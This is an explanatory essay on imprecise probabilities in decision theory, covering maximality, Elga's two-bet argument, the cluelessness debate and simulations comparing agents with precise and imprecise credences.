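An agent with imprecise credences has a set of coherent probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The agent's credence in a claim is the range of values the members give it. The agent considers one claim more likely than another only if every member does. When the agent learns something, each member updates in the usual Bayesian way.

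Such ranges can arise from ordinary credences. For example, credences of 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B allow anything from 0.3 to 0.6 for "A and B". Presuming independence gives 0.42, but an agent that doesn't want to presume anything can keep the whole range.

Expected value is no longer a single number either, so the agent needs a new rule for choosing. Under the maximality rule, it prefers one option to another only if that option has the higher expected value according to every probability function in the set. It may choose any option unless it prefers another one to it. If the agent's probability for a claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true has an expected value between $10 and $80. The agent must buy the ticket at $5 and refuse it at $90, but at $50 it may do either.

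### A small improvement

Giving a claim a range of probabilities is different from giving it a probability of 1/2, even though both can leave an agent with no preference between two options. The difference appears when one option is slightly improved. Suppose the agent can choose a ticket that pays $100 if A is true or one that pays $100 if A is false. The table shows how much more the first ticket is worth than the second, with and without a $1 bonus for choosing the first.

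| Credence in A | No bonus | $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −$80 | −$79 |
| 0.5 | $0 | $1 |
| 0.8 | $60 | $61 |

An agent with a credence of 1/2 is indifferent between the tickets until the dollar bonus breaks the tie. An agent with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 still can't rank them, because under some of its probability functions, the second ticket's expected value is higher by much more than a dollar. It would need a bonus of more than $80 to prefer the first ticket. With a range of 0.49 to 0.51, a bonus of more than $2 would be enough.

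Evidence can also be too weak to settle a comparison, but the agent still uses it. Suppose the agent learns something nine times as likely if A is true as if A is false. This multiplies the odds of A in each probability function by nine, so a range of 0.1 to 0.8 for the probability of A becomes 0.5 to 0.97.

A range of 0 to 1 does not move, because for any credence, some function in the set has that value after the update. An agent that starts with this range for a conjecture will still have it after confirming a million cases, unless the evidence proves or refutes the conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia, and reports that the statistician Peter Walley accepts it as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance. Walley recommends ranges nearly as wide. If the agent starts with 0.01 to 0.99, three independent pieces of evidence as strong as the one above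 raise the lower end to 0.88. But someone has to choose 0.01 rather than 0.0001, and that choice determines how quickly the agent learns.

### Against always acting on a best guess

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) defends ranges of probability for questions on which many considerations conflict. Its main example is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but careless developers might ignore it and gain ground. Someone who has thought hard about these considerations may find that the evidence favours neither answer, without finding the two equally likely. To reach a single number, they would have to weigh the considerations arbitrarily.

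In his illustration, this person's credence that a pause would help is 0.45 to 0.65. They give some weight to an open letter in favour of a pause, and the number of signatures then rises from 34,000 to 40,000. If this raised the odds by 5 per cent, the new range would be about 0.46 to 0.66. That range still includes 1/2, so although they have learned something, they still can't say whether a pause would help.

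The ends of a range can be just as arbitrary as a single number. DiGiovanni accepts that no exact range is right, because the underlying beliefs are vague, but he thinks a range goes less far beyond the evidence than a single number does.

He also rejects the suggestion that an agent should average the functions in its set. An agent that is unsure how to weigh the considerations will usually also be unsure how to weigh the functions. The result of weighting them equally depends on the scale, which is the old problem with the Principle of Indifference. The middle of the range from 0.1 to 0.8 is 0.45 if the agent measures in probabilities, 0.67 in odds and 0.40 in log odds. An agent forced to name a number can do so without adopting it as its credence. When it has to act, it can choose between the remaining options on other grounds, such as a duty to keep promises.

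Forecasters' records are evidence against DiGiovanni, since precise forecasts of world events often score much better than chance, and correcting them can improve their scores further. He replies that nobody has a comparable record for the distant future, and that we can't infer from success in one field how precise to be in a very different one. He also objects to judging credences by their average results, because an average requires a distribution of problems, and choosing one already assumes precise beliefs about which problems the agent faces. This objection has little force when the agent has settled a random sample of the claims it faces, because the sample supplies the weights for the average, but it is much stronger without such a sample.

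Another objection is that an ideal reasoner would have a precise credence. DiGiovanni answers that this would not tell us what our own credences should be. When a reader suggested that the trouble with precise credences mostly comes from our lack of logical omniscience, he replied that our indeterminacy does not vanish just because an omniscient agent would lack it. This is correct, and Savage's bettor is likewise uncertain about his digit even though an ideal agent would be certain of it. But the bettor can still have a precise credence of 0.1, so falling short of the ideal allows an agent to have a range without showing that it needs one.

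### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to imprecise credences comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. He imagines offering you two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, your opinion of H will not change between them, and you care only about money. If you accept both bets, you win $15 on one and lose $10 on the other, for a certain gain of $5. If p is your credence in H, the expected values are:

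Bet A: 15 − 25p

Bet B: 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and Bet B if p is above 0.4. An agent with a precise credence will therefore take at least one of them, and an agent with a credence of 1/2 will take both. With a range of 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of Bet A is between −$5 and $12.50, and that of Bet B is between −$7.50 and $10. An agent who judges each bet by itself may refuse both and pass up the $5 that taking both guarantees.

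Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. You could bet according to the midpoint of your range, 0.45, but you would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and a precise price is as hard to justify as a precise credence. You could also refuse Bet A and plan to accept Bet B. However, Bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered you Bet A, so Elga thinks someone who cares only about money has no reason to let that offer affect their decision about Bet B.

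Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule that escapes the argument. It tells the agent to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. An agent with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 can reason backwards from the second offer:

1. If it has accepted Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees $5. Keeping Bet A alone could be worth as little as −$5, so it will accept Bet B.
2. If it has refused Bet A, Bet B could be worth as little as −$7.50, so it will refuse that too and end with nothing.
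3. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so it accepts.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that this rule survives his argument, but points out that it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle by Roger White shows how this can happen. Someone picks a claim you know nothing about, so your range for it is 0 to 1. They hide the markings on a fair coin, write the claim on one side and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and toss the coin.

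Before you look, your credence in heads is 1/2. Suppose you look and see the claim face up. The coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads widens to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if you see the negation. Suppose you will have to choose between $40 and a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Without looking, you value the ticket at $50 and take it. After looking, you take the $40, because the ticket's lowest expected value is now zero. If you foresee this, you will pay up to $10 not to look. Someone who gave the claim a credence of 1/2 would take the ticket whether or not they looked.

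Other replies question Elga's standard. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objects that Elga calculates the value of each bet as if the other did not exist. He shows that at least one of the usual rules for imprecise credences satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement, while the most permissive rules violate even the weaker version. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids the argument by treating imprecise credences as a kind of vagueness.

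A bounded agent can solve this problem by comparing whole plans. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both according to every probability function in its set, so maximality rules out refusing both. The simplest precaution is to accept Bet A, since the agent then can't refuse both. A program can commit to a plan before the first offer, as Aisha can by writing her card before take-off, though Elga would say that a perfectly rational agent can't be bound by a plan. He aims his argument at perfectly rational agents, and says in a footnote that it isn't a problem for theories about how a non-ideal agent should use imprecise credences.

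### The debate about cluelessness

In 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, held a competition for critiques of a related argument by DiGiovanni. It concerns impartial altruism, the aim of doing what is best for everyone affected, however distant. Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, sets out its three premises, which in outline are:

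1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealized version of you, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds to expect the idealized value of one action to be higher than, lower than or equal to that of the other.
3. Your understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions, at least because there are many possible consequences you have not thought of.

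It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. Other values, such as honesty, can still guide a choice.

The competition drew 76 essays. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they held back an additional prize of up to $50,000.

One winning essay argues that even an agent with very wide ranges can rule out more options than maximality does. Suppose your credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and you can choose $40, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, or a ticket that pays $100 if H is false. Maximality permits the $40, because each ticket is worth less than $40 under some probability function in your set. But the $40 is not the best option under any function, since at least one ticket is always worth $50 or more. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the tickets is worth $50 under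 every function, so you should prefer the toss to the $40. The essay recommends choosing an option that is strictly best under some function. One judge objected that this is very thin support. The example supports the objection, because the ticket on H is the best option if H has a probability of 0.8 but is worth only $10 if the probability is 0.1.

Another winner objects that under maximality, a single probability function that ranks two options differently from the rest can turn a clear preference into no preference. It proposes degrees of preference, such as the difference between the midpoints of the two options' value ranges, divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The ticket on H is worth $10 to $80 and the ticket against it $20 to $90, so the first scores (45 − 55)/(35 + 35), or −0.14. Adding a $1 bonus to the first ticket raises its score to −0.13, so small improvements now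 affect the degree of preference. But the score depends on the exact ends of the ranges, which one judge considered hopelessly fuzzy, and it relies on midpoints, which Elga had already criticized.

Chappell rejects the argument and defends fallible best guesses. He grants that it is often extremely hard to tell which action is best, but thinks this does not come close to showing that no one could reasonably form a view. DiGiovanni finds it arbitrary to pick a number without a good procedure for doing so. Chappell replies that one credence may still be better supported than the others, even if no procedure reliably finds it. He also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to be good in the long run. He thinks we should be less sure that all three premises are true than that starting a nuclear war would be worse for the world.

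A critic in the comments imagines an "Anti-Richard" who makes the opposite judgement about nuclear war, perhaps because the survivors would be more careful, and asks why we should trust Richard Chappell over him. Chappell answers that one can ask the same about any philosophical disagreement, including whether to expect the future to resemble the past. The critic replies that people who misjudged cliffs died, whereas nothing has tested anyone's judgement about the far future. This difference is important for an agent that cares about accuracy. Chappell may be right that some precise credence is best supported, but without feedback the agent cannot tell whether its best guess is close to it.

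### Simulated agents

*The Learning Trap*, an entry in the same competition, uses simulations to test agents with precise and imprecise credences. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and the person who submitted it reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, an agent has 500 turns. On each turn it can try one of ten projects or choose a safe option worth 0. The true value of each project is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about half are harmful. Trying a project gives the agent a noisy measurement of its value. The agents with imprecise credences begin with a set of bell curves whose means range from −1.5 to 1.5. The results are averages over 300 runs.

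| Agent | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | 661 |
| Imprecise, picks at random among permitted options | 670 |
| Imprecise, acts only if a project beats the safe option under every function | 0 |
| Picks projects at random | About 0 |

The difference between the first two agents is small enough to be due to chance. The third agent never tried a project. It needed evidence to narrow its ranges, and it could get evidence only by acting. The second agent had the same ranges but chose freely, and its list of permitted options shrank from eleven to one.

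In the second simulation, the agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values, with no useful evidence. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a precise best guess earned 0.001 on average, the same as tossing a coin and indistinguishable from 0. *The Learning Trap* concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

The third model compares staying in a familiar field, worth 1 a turn, with exploring an unfamiliar one. If the new field is good, it is worth 2 a turn. If it is bad, the agent finds out after one turn, loses 50 and goes back. Over T turns, exploring is better if the probability that the field is good exceeds:

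51/(T + 51)

The threshold probability for exploring is 0.34 with 100 turns and 0.09 with 500. An agent with a range of 0.15 to 0.9 should therefore explore if it has 500 turns, because exploring is better under every probability function in its set.

These results depend on assumptions that favour learning. In the first simulation the agent gets immediate feedback on what it wants to know, and in the third a single turn reveals everything about the new field. DiGiovanni replies in the comments that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse a verdict. He adds that we don't know T. If it could be anything from 50 to 500, the threshold could be anything from 0.51 to 0.09, and the agent with a range of 0.15 to 0.9 can no longer rank the two policies. He also says he never recommended inaction as a default. Still, the simulations show that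 an agent shouldn't treat being unable to rank its options as a reason to choose the safe one, at least where trying things would teach it something.

### Ranges for logical claims

The usual argument for ranges of probability does not apply easily to logical uncertainty. Defenders of ranges typically say that the evidence is too unspecific to justify a single number, and as Elga emphasizes, they don't think faster computers would help. Weirich writes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that reflection cannot make up for a lack of information. But an agent wondering whether a number is prime has all the information it needs, and enough reflection would settle the question.

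Limited computing power can be another reason to use a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Miriam Schoenfield's view that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that real agents needn't have one because their computational capacity is limited. Richard Bradley (2017), in *Imprecise Bayesianism*, also sets aside idealizations such as logical omniscience and treats imprecise credences as part of a theory of bounded rationality.

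A range of probabilities can help when an agent doesn't know how reliable its quick judgement is. An agent has no reason to use one for a remote digit of pi, because every quick method gives 0.1. Suppose instead that a number near 10^100 looks prime at a glance. The right credence is about 0.02 if the agent's glances work as well as they do on short numbers, but only the base rate of about 0.004 if they are uninformative. An agent that can't say how far to trust its glance could reasonably use a range of 0.004 to 0.02. This is a much better fallback than 1/2, since every value in the range makes a $100 ticket worth $2 or less. The range also shows that the most useful calculation would be to test whether the agent's glances work on long numbers.

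A wide range provides no guarantee of accuracy. The Brier score applies to single numbers, so an agent that must report one has to choose it from its range. If the range is 0.1 to 0.8 and the claim is true, the agent's score could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.81, whereas reporting 1/2 guarantees 0.25, the best possible worst case. A range is most useful before the agent has to commit to a single number, when it can still calculate more or choose an option that does well under every probability function.

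Ranges also take more computing, and finding an exact range is at least as hard as checking coherence. An agent could instead compare two or three plausible estimates, as with the long numbers, and see whether they lead to the same choice.
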